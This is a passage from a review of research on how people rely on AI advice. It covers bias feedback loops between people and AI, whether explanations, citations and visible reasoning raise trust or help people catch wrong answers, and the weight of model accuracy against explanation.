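| 3 | Alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

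People who had used the AI kept making the same error as the AI when they later worked without it. People who first practised alone made the error as often as the others once they started using the AI.

Vicente and Matute consider whether people needed time to start paying attention again or had learned a new rule from the AI. The results favour learning. Inattentive people should also have made mistakes on samples with 60% dark cells, which were about as hard to judge, but former AI users got almost all of those right. They were also more likely to call evenly mixed samples positive, although the AI had never labelled any. In the third experiment, they did so for an average of 3.72 of five samples, compared with 2.65 in the group that had not yet used the AI. Someone who had learned to call a sample positive at 40% dark cells would make exactly these errors.

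In the second experiment, 58% of participants who used the AI said they had noticed errors, as did 81% of participants in the third. Individual error rates varied widely, so the averages probably combine people who copied most of the AI's errors with others who copied few or none. The second phase followed directly after the first, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts for days or weeks.

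### From people to machines and back

Machine-learning systems often learn their biases from people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a small bias from people to an AI and then to other people.

Glickman and Sharot briefly showed 50 participants groups of 12 faces and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers answered "sad" 65% of the time. The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When a network can't find a reliable pattern in its training data, it can still improve its accuracy by favouring the more common answer. In an extreme test, the researchers trained a network on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", and it classified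 every group as sad.

New participants judged faces, saw another answer and could then change their own. The researchers varied where that answer came from and what they told participants about it. The last column shows how much more often participants answered "sad" *before* seeing the other answer than they had at the start of the experiment.

| Real source | What people were told | Switched when the answers differed | Change in first answers |
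|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | +6.4 points |
| AI | another person | 17% | +3.9 points |
| other people | AI | 32% | +2.5 points |
| other people | another person | 11% | +0.9 points, possibly chance |

People gave their first answers without help, so a change in those answers must reflect learning rather than copying. People learned most when the answers came from the AI and they knew it. The label had a particularly strong effect on how often people switched answers. They switched to human answers labelled "AI" about as often as to the AI's own.

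In a further experiment, Glickman and Sharot tested whether people can learn a bias they don't already have. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, and at first they showed no overall bias. After working with an algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points on average, they overstated it by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 before. In a longer follow-up with 50 people, the bias reached 5.0 points. People therefore didn't need an existing bias to learn the algorithm's, though they absorbed only a small part of it. Participants also said that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured effects were equal.

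Only the last main experiment involved demographic groups. It used pictures of financial managers produced by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. Participants saw six faces at a time and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose White men 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

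This is the most direct evidence here that people can absorb a demographic bias from an AI, but the participants were guessing someone's occupation, not deciding whom to hire. They made their second set of choices right after seeing the pictures, so the effect may fade. Glickman and Sharot also followed the feedback loop only once, from people to a network to other people, without training a second network on the newly biased answers. Their experiments therefore don't show whether the bias would keep growing or level off.

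## Do explanations raise trust, and do they help people reject wrong advice?

People may copy a system's mistakes in part because they see its answer but not the reasons for it. Developers add explanations partly to fix this. A loan officer who can see why a credit model recommended a refusal may notice when the reason is bad. But an explanation can also make a recommendation more convincing whether or not it is right, which would lead her to follow bad advice as well as good.

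### The main kinds of explanation

Haag (2026) distinguishes feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). Developers can also build a model simple enough for people to read.

| Kind | What the user sees | After a recommendation to refuse a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much each input pushed the prediction up or down | Existing debts raised the applicant's risk score by 15 points, and a steady job lowered it by 5 |
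| Examples | Similar past cases and how they turned out | Five past applicants had similar finances, and four of them defaulted |
| Counterfactual | A small change that would have led to a different prediction | The model would have recommended approval for $8,000 instead of $12,000 |
| Simple model | The whole rule | A scorecard gives points for income, debts and years in work, and shows the pass mark |

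The first three usually describe a complicated model from the outside. SHAP, a popular method for feature attribution, changes the inputs and records how the prediction changes. LIME, another popular method, fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one on cases similar to the one being explained. Both are approximations, so they can misdescribe how the model reached its answer. A simple model avoids this problem because the user can read the rule it applies. Chatbots can also explain their answers in sentences.

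### Do explanations raise trust?

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined the results of 90 studies and found that people trust AI systems slightly more when the systems are more explainable. The average correlation was 0.196 in a random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to differ between studies. At that size, explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The abstract calls the relationship moderate, but the results section calls it weak, which fits the paper's own definition of a weak correlation as one between 0.1 and 0.3.

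The studies' results also varied a good deal, and about 78% of that variation reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Judging by the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation could be almost zero in some settings and nearly 0.4 in others. The studies covered subjects as different as data governance and user interface design, so we can learn little from the average about any particular kind of explanation.

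Nor does the correlation show that explanations cause trust, since the influence could run the other way, as in Rehman's survey of AI users.

More information doesn't always increase trust. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) varied how much students on an online course learned about the algorithm that calculated their grades from their classmates' assessments. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. Giving them more detail lowered their trust again. Students whose grade met their expectations trusted the system about equally, however much information they received.

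People may also care less about how a system works than about who built it. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that gave residents a tool for calculating their carbon footprint. The residents appreciated its detailed account of the data and calculations, but they trusted it mainly because researchers, rather than a company, had made it. In Lee and See's terms, they judged the tool more by its purpose than by its process.

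An explanation may not make a system feel much more transparent. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. About half also saw SHAP attributions. The researchers tampered with the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time.

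People who found the AI more transparent trusted its competence much more and held it more responsible for the result. They also switched to its answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency can encourage overreliance by raising trust and shifting responsibility to the machine.

The experiment gives only limited support for this conclusion because the researchers randomly assigned explanations, not the feeling of transparency. The explanations had a modest effect on that feeling (a correlation of 0.23), but their correlations with trust and with switching to wrong answers were both about 0.1, which could be due to chance.

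### Do explanations make decisions more accurate?

Haag combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks, in which people choose between fixed answers. AI advice with explanations raised people's accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with AI advice alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanations.

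Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's "risk of bias", which is how likely it is that flaws in the study's design, conduct or reporting distorted its result. This is unrelated to demographic bias. A study gets a worse rating if, for example, the researchers don't explain how they assigned people to groups, or if they drop eligible participants afterwards.

| Studies | Gain from adding explanations to AI advice (standard deviations) |
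|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05, possibly chance |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |

When Haag left out the studies with a high risk of bias, the average gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

The type of explanation made no detectable difference to accuracy. Feature attributions improved it by 0.11 standard deviations and examples by 0.07, while counterfactuals reduced it by 0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

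A gain in accuracy doesn't show that people have become better at rejecting wrong advice. If an AI is much more accurate than its users, anything that persuades them to follow it more often will raise their scores. In an experiment by Lai and colleagues on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with an AI that explained its answers. The AI scored 87% by itself, so they would have done better by copying its answer every time.

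### Explanations that hide mistakes

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed this incentive to copy by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

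Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. Everyone earned money for correct answers and found out after each question whether they had been right.

On the beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy alone and 89% with the AI's answers and confidence scores, which was also better than the AI alone. With added highlights for the AI's answer, they averaged 88%. Explanations did not detectably improve overall accuracy in any of the tasks, even when one of the researchers chose the highlights by hand. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a gain as small as the average in Haag's review, or about half a percentage point on the beer reviews.

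On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The overall scores didn't show these opposite effects because they combined both cases. With explanations, people relied on the AI more, but not more appropriately.

The book reviews were an exception. The highlights improved accuracy on them by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues note that most people could judge those particular reviews correctly on their own. Participants may have noticed some obvious mistakes early on and learned to depend on the AI less. About 30% of the people who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered logic questions.

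The researchers also tried to make people more sceptical by showing the evidence for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their final accuracy did not detectably improve. As in the census experiment with confidence scores, people who doubt the AI still have to find the right answer themselves.

People liked some explanations that did not measurably improve their accuracy. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw hand-picked highlights said the AI had helped them, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The highlights showed evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure.

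A sample of participants' descriptions of how they worked suggests one reason why explanations exposed so few errors. Among people who had explanations, 42% said they had used them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning, while 9% mentioned using the highlights to read faster.

### A model with nothing to hide

Those highlights were approximate descriptions of a complicated model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people do better when they can see exactly how a model works. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of apartments in New York.

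The model predicted each apartment's price with a simple sum, adding, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw these amounts next to the predicted price, while others saw only the prediction. The researchers also varied whether the model used two facts about each apartment or eight, but both versions gave the same predictions for the ordinary apartments.

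People who could see the workings of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions. In the first experiment, they were also slightly more confident in those predictions than people with the hidden eight-fact model, but not in the second. They did not follow the model more closely in either experiment. They would have done better on ordinary apartments if they had, because the model was more accurate than they were.

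The more revealing test used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model didn't account for this unusual layout and added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see how the model calculated the price had the information to spot the mistake, but in the first two experiments they corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

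Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the figures were distracting people from the apartment, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that it had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, seeing the workings made people correct the price less, but only when they had not been warned.

The third experiment also fits this explanation. Its participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, and seeing the model's workings then did no detectable harm. They may have noticed the extra bathrooms while making their own estimates. They also had their own first guess in front of them when they gave a final price, whereas participants in the first two experiments saw their guess of what the model would say. For people who understood the model well, that guess would have been too high.

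Showing people more of the model didn't help either. In the first two experiments, people who saw how the eight-fact model worked were the worst at guessing its predictions and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

The visible workings did help the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the model's figures that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. Explanations may therefore be more useful to someone with time to examine a model than to someone who has to decide one case after another.

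### When checking is easier than solving

Results like these led some researchers to conclude that explanations reduce overreliance only when combined with cognitive forcing, or making people think before they accept advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed instead that explanations had failed because, in most earlier experiments, checking them took about as much effort as doing the task.

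They argue that people weigh effort against reward. Someone given an AI's answer can accept it, solve the problem alone or use the explanation to check the answer. Accepting it takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time, and its explanations always let the user see whether an answer is right. If a problem takes 60 seconds to solve and an explanation takes 10 seconds to check, checking first takes 22 seconds on average (10 + 0.2 × 60), because the user still has to solve the problems the AI got wrong. If the problem takes only 5 seconds to solve and the explanation takes 4 to check, checking first takes 5 seconds on average (4 + 0.2 × 5), so the explanation saves no time.

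Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of each maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In the first of five studies, with 340 people, showing the route reduced overreliance when the mazes were 50 by 50 squares. It made no detectable difference on mazes of 10 by 10, as the researchers had predicted. They had also predicted a benefit on mazes of 25 by 25, but didn't find one.

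The other studies, which brought the total to 731 people, supported the account more consistently. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check. For example, a line drawn on the maze is easier to follow than written directions such as "left, up, right", which people have to trace themselves. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more by being right. In the last study, they placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to understand.

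In the speed-dating experiments, by contrast, paying people for correct answers made no detectable difference to their trust in the model. This may be because extra effort was less useful there than in the maze task. People can check a route through a maze by following it, but they can't confirm whether a stranger wanted a second date by thinking harder.

Fok and Weld, who both worked on the experiment with beer reviews, argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They compare useful explanations to solutions of certain mathematical puzzles. For example, it can take an extremely long time to find a way to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but checking a proposed colouring is quick because you only have to look at each link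 once.

Even an AI that is usually wrong can help people if they can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who identifies 80% of images correctly, working with an AI that identifies only 10% correctly. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she can accept its answer in those cases and use her own judgment in the rest. Her accuracy then rises to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

### Does the evidence fit?

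To test their claim, Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. Each result concerned whether people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone.

| Could people verify the answer from the explanation? | Results | Did people with the AI beat both? |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but they also did so without explanations |
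| Yes | 5 | Yes |

The perfect fit is weaker evidence than it looks because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, when the results were already known. They also counted an explanation as a success only if people beat both benchmarks, so one that helped people catch some errors but fell short of that would count as a failure.

Their account does explain why Haag found no detectable difference between types of explanation, since the same format can be enough to check one answer and useless for checking another. A highlighted sentence from a reliable encyclopedia is enough to verify where Einstein was born. But a highlighted sentence praising a film's special effects doesn't show that a review is positive, because the next paragraph may call the film terrible. Haag reasons differently but reaches a similar conclusion, suggesting that explanations help when their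 form suits the thinking a task requires.

The account also explains why most of the explanations in the apartment and review experiments didn't help. People can't work out what an apartment sold for from knowing that the model adds $350,000 for a bathroom, and they have to read a review to check the highlights against it.

The effort of checking explains less well why explanations can do harm. If people simply ignore explanations that take too much effort to check, seeing the model's workings should not have affected how well they corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment. To explain why their corrections got worse, one also has to assume that explanations use up attention or make the advice more persuasive. The effort of checking also does not explain why highlights helped people with the AI's mistakes on book reviews but not on beer reviews, since both kinds of review should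 take similar effort to check.

The maze experiments show what explanations can achieve under ideal conditions. They were designed so that every right answer came with a valid route and every wrong answer with a visibly broken one. Outside the laboratory, an AI can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer or a bad explanation for a right one. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis, but the patient may still have cancer. The doctor has to examine the scan from the beginning, so the explanation saves her no work.

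A loan officer is in a worse position because she can't verify a prediction of default when she makes her decision. Repayment depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, such as the applicant losing a job. An attribution might show that the model used the wrong income figure, but it can't show that a carefully made prediction will turn out to be wrong.

This uncertainty also makes it harder to say what counts as overreliance. Fok and Weld imagine an AI giving the same advice on two identical loan applications, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the usual definition, following the advice was appropriate for the first loan and overreliance for the second, although nobody could have told the applications apart beforehand. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by what a person could know at the time. Following the AI would be appropriate whenever it was more likely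 than the person to be right. By that standard, an explanation could help a loan officer without exposing any single wrong prediction, if it helped her recognise the kinds of applicant she judges better than the model does.

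## What do a chatbot's written explanations and sources do to reliance?

People can check many of the things they ask a chatbot about, whereas a loan officer can't look up whether a borrower will repay. A chatbot's explanation could give people facts to check, and its sources could show them where to look.

A chatbot's explanations differ from the feature attributions that come with a credit model, which are attempts, however rough, to describe how the model reached its prediction. The same language model usually writes both the chatbot's answer and the explanation, and it writes fluently whether or not the answer is right. The explanation gives reasons to think the answer is correct, but it may not describe how the model produced that answer.

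Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) prepared an experiment for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* by asking ChatGPT why the right answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. ChatGPT wrote a paragraph supporting each answer.

Users don't always realise that an explanation can be made to order like this. Before the experiment, the researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Many of them, especially those who knew little about language models, thought its explanations showed how it had reached its answers. One participant who knew more said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

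### Explanations raise reliance on right and wrong answers

In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta that was wrong half the time. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, some with three links to real and relevant web pages, some with both and some with neither. The last column of the table gives people's accuracy across Theta's right and wrong answers combined.

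| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The first row looks odd because people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

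Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten points. Their effect on right answers could be due to chance, but the difference between their effects on right and wrong answers was statistically significant.

Adding explanations to sources could still help people who use a more accurate chatbot. Explanations helped people accept Theta's right answers, and Kim and colleagues note that real chatbots are much more accurate than Theta. If people's behaviour stayed the same, adding explanations to sources would improve their overall accuracy once Theta was right more than about 57% of the time, though they would still accept more of its mistakes than with sources alone.

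Explanations also made people less inclined to question Theta. When it gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, 65% of people said they would ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it gave an explanation. Follow-up questions can expose a chatbot's errors, but people may not ask them if the first reply seems complete.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier.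 People still agreed with the answers with contradictory explanations about as often as they agreed with wrong answers that had no explanation (73%).

### Links that few people open

Sources expose few mistakes if people don't read them. In the same experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but opened none. Part of this gap may exist because careful people open more links. Even people who opened a source accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time.

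Citations can raise trust in a chatbot's answers even when people rarely check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and people had to hover over a number to see the web address. They did so for fewer than 10% of the answers with citations. Citations still raised trust, and one raised it about as much as five.

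Some participants saw citations that were random web addresses from other people's questions. These also raised trust, but less than relevant citations did, which is puzzling because the two looked identical until someone checked them. The researchers found even the relevant citations by searching the web after ChatGPT had written its reply, so the answers did not come from them.

People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Ding and colleagues think people check citations when they are already suspicious, but some participants may have lost trust because of what they found.

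In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested the effect of links on a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read Google's AI-written answers to nine searches, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Links raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and broken, invented links had the same effect as valid ones. People with more trust in the answers clicked more often but spent less time on the results.

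These results are compatible with the benefit that Kim and colleagues found, because their links led to mostly accurate pages, where a person could discover that Theta was wrong. Li and Aral measured trust in answers whose text was the same regardless of the links. Together, the experiments suggest that people benefit from good sources when they read them, but that sources, even bad ones, also reassure people who don't read them.

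Chatbots often mention evidence without linking to it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 368,644 real exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. The chatbot appealed to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of its answers, but gave a web address in only 1.33%. Some links that users saw may be missing from the saved conversations.

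Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. They tended to check and disagree more when the chatbot appealed to authority, so such appeals don't seem to silence users. However, chatbots may appeal to authority more often on contested subjects, which could explain the pattern. The records don't show whether users clicked on links or looked things up elsewhere.

### Evidence on the same page

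People read far more of the evidence when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to act as fact-checkers. An AI judged each of eight claims true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could use the verdict or do more research. The two documents the verdict was based on were hidden in boxes beside it, each of which opened with one click.

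Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. This fits the idea that people check more when checking takes less effort. The task probably also encouraged checking, because the researchers had designed it to make people evaluate the AI.

The experiment also varied the explanation. One group read why the AI had reached its verdict, another read which pieces of evidence made it more or less certain, and a third read only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty.

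| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations had no detectable effect on whether people used the verdicts, right or wrong. People who saw explanations read less, apparently without making worse decisions, though groups of about 70 people are too small to rule out a modest effect. The rates for wrong verdicts look much better than in the Theta experiment but can't be fairly compared with them, because a fact-checker who doubted a verdict could ask for more research, whereas someone who doubted Theta had to commit to the opposite answer.

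Participants who trusted the AI more tended to say they based more of their decisions on its explanations (a correlation of 0.26) and fewer on the evidence (−0.29). Each correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. Trust could also be either a cause or a result of what participants relied on. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", but others may have trusted the AI until they read the evidence and found a mistake.

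This experiment also produced the correlation of 0.425 between trust in the AI and use of its verdicts that appears in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by Jingyi Sun that reprints the fact-checking paper. The figure is doubtful because Warren and colleagues report a negative correlation, between −0.17 and −0.35, within each of the three groups. They found no detectable difference in trust between the groups, so the overall correlation should be negative too. At least one of these figures is probably a mistake.

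### Explanations that cite the question

Most of these participants had little expertise in the questions they were judging. *AI, Take the Wheel* studied 23 experienced trivia players, who competed in nine teams with help from 16 AI agents. The teams had to make two kinds of decision about their AI teammates.

In one part of the game, an AI could answer for its team before anyone saw its answer. Letting an AI answer this way is delegation, as in Miller's trust fall game. A wrong answer could lose the team points and its chance to answer, so teams could mute an AI they didn't trust. An AI's recent accuracy best predicted whether a team would mute it. The researchers estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, though teams usually muted an AI later than they should have.

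In the other part, a team gave its own answer and then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation. Teams were right 43% of the time at first and 82% after seeing the AIs' answers. They abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Teams can easily check whether a proposed answer fits a cited clue because they have the question in front of them.

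However, the explanations were not randomly assigned, so the citations may not have caused the switching. An AI that cites clues may also be better at answering, or may cite them mainly on easier questions.

The teams also responded to features that are weak signs of a right answer. Coherent explanations that showed an understanding of the question best predicted that the answer was right, but teams tended to choose explanations with quotations and with wording close to the question's. Of the strongest predictors, only citing evidence predicted both that the AI was right and that the team would choose its answer.

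In recordings of the games, teams cited an explanation aloud for only 4.4% of their decisions to revise an answer, and agreement between AIs for 54.8%. An AI's agreement with the team could also mislead it. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time.

### Watching the model reason

Some chatbots now show users the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer, or a summary of it. This text seems closer to a record of how the model reached its answer than an explanation written afterwards. But *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research that found it isn't always faithful either, and that bad reasoning can accompany a right answer.

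Palod and colleagues tested how the text affects readers by asking high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to eight hard science and maths problems from an Indian entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and few participants could solve the problems themselves. Each row of the table represents a group of 25 people.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
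|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In these figures, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more of both. The results therefore don't support the paper's abstract, which describes reasoning as persuasive whether or not the answer is correct. Showing arguments for and against the answer seems to help people most in spotting mistakes, but each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so a seven-point gap could easily be chance.

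Participants found the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and the full reasoning the least helpful. Yet a different model had written the one-sided argument after the answer was produced. People evidently preferred a clear case for the answer to the text that came before it.

A much larger experiment gives better evidence that visible reasoning can lead people to follow an AI when they shouldn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people decided which job candidates to hire. In the first 20 cases, the participant and the AI both received information about each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, the participant also learned how well the candidate's personality fitted the job, which mattered more than either education or experience. Participants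 read beforehand that the AI didn't have this information.

People rightly followed the AI less in the second half, but the drop was smaller when they could see its reasoning. They agreed with it in 77.3% of cases without the reasoning, 81.3% with a short version and 81.7% with a long one. The extra fact raised their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning, 16.2 points with the short version and 15.0 points with the long one. The gains with reasoning may have been smaller partly because seeing it had already slightly improved decisions in the first half.

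The long version persuaded people no more than the short one. Perhaps seeing a machine reason matters more than what it writes. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people who used a chatbot that displayed its thinking took the time it spent as a sign of effort, and users of a version designed to offer expertise described trusting it more.

Readers do notice some flaws in the content. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one AI judgment each about whether a pictured situation was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted errors in some of the reasoning, and they asked participants whether the reasoning they saw contained a factual or logical error.

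| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Participants' trust correlated at 0.82 with how much they agreed with the verdict, and Park and colleagues conclude that people often trust reasoning because they like the answer it reaches, even when the reasoning is flawed. Flaws also mattered, since trust fell by about a point when the reasoning contradicted itself or invented something. People might catch fewer errors in ordinary use, where nobody asks them to look for any.

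Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but did not detectably change their trust or agreement, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected this effect. Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice and also the most common in the reasoning examined from six real models.

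## Does accuracy or explanation count for more?

People can judge a machine-learning system by its results or by the reasons it gives. Most experiments vary only one of these, so they can't show which matters more. A few vary both, or compare the effect of explanations with that of seeing results.

### Truthful and random explanations

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to act as social media administrators for a company with a young audience. Participants classified 15 tweets as offensive or not, then classified the same tweets again with a machine-learning classifier's prediction for each one. The analysis covers 286 people in nine groups, about 32 per group.

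The classifier came in three versions, which were 97%, 76% and 3% accurate. The 3% version was the 97% version trained on reversed labels. Some participants saw only the verdicts. Others also saw highlights on the four words that had most influenced each verdict, and the rest saw highlights on random words.

The two kinds of highlight differed in *fidelity*, which is how truthfully an explanation describes the model. When the researchers gave the classifiers only the four most influential words of each tweet, the classification stayed the same at least 97% of the time, compared with 72–77% for four random words.

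Participants rated their trust on a 19-statement questionnaire. The researchers also measured how often participants abandoned a correct answer for the classifier's wrong one, as a share of the times they could have done so. The table gives the average trust score, with this share in brackets.

| Classifier's accuracy | Truthful highlights | Random highlights | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 (36%) | 2.7 (17%) | 3.0 (6%) |
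| 76% | 2.6 (12%) | 2.2 (13%) | 2.6 (11%) |
| 3% | 1.9 (7%) | 2.0 (7%) | 2.0 (9%) |

More accurate classifiers got higher trust scores, whatever the explanation. Explanations never raised the scores. Truthful and random highlights both lowered trust in the best classifier, only random highlights lowered trust in the middle one, and neither made a detectable difference to the worst. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that even truthful highlights can lower trust because the words that are statistically important in a classifier may not be the ones a person would pick.

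They conclude that accuracy matters more than explanations. This conclusion depends partly on the 3% classifier, which is too inaccurate for anyone to sell. Trust in the 97% and 76% classifiers differed by 0.1 to 0.5 points, while trust in the 76% classifier differed by 0.4 points between truthful and random highlights. If the study had included only these two classifiers, accuracy and explanations might have looked about equally important.

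The worst classifier was also more useful than participants realised. It always gave the opposite verdict to the best one, so anyone who reversed its answers would have been right 97% of the time. But participants rated it much less predictable than the best classifier. Similarly, people given reversed confidence scores often failed to see that they could read them backwards.

People's ratings of the best classifier didn't match their behaviour. They rated their trust in it highest when it gave no explanation, but were most likely to follow its wrong predictions when they saw truthful highlights. However, each person had only about one chance to do so, so the gap between 36% and 6% amounts to about ten people at most. The researchers call the behavioural results ambiguous. A later paper cites their follow-up study, *It's Complicated* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2022), as further evidence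 that people's trust and behaviour don't always match.

In another experiment, reported in *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), people estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from a model of high or low accuracy. They trusted the accurate model more. Human-like explanations had no general effect on trust, but they raised it when the model was accurate. Perhaps people prefer explanations that resemble a person's reasoning to a few highlighted words. The tasks also differed, though, so something other than the type of explanation may have reversed the result.

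### Seeing results or seeing reasons

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) gave all participants the same AI but varied what they learned about it. In two similar experiments with 1,511 people in total, participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date. They judged 12 couples without the AI's help, then revised each estimate after seeing the AI's. The AI was about 79% accurate.

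Some participants saw a chart of the facts that most affected the AI's predictions in general. Others saw a chart of the facts that affected its prediction for the couple in question, and the rest saw no explanation. About half the participants also got outcome feedback, learning after each couple what had really happened.

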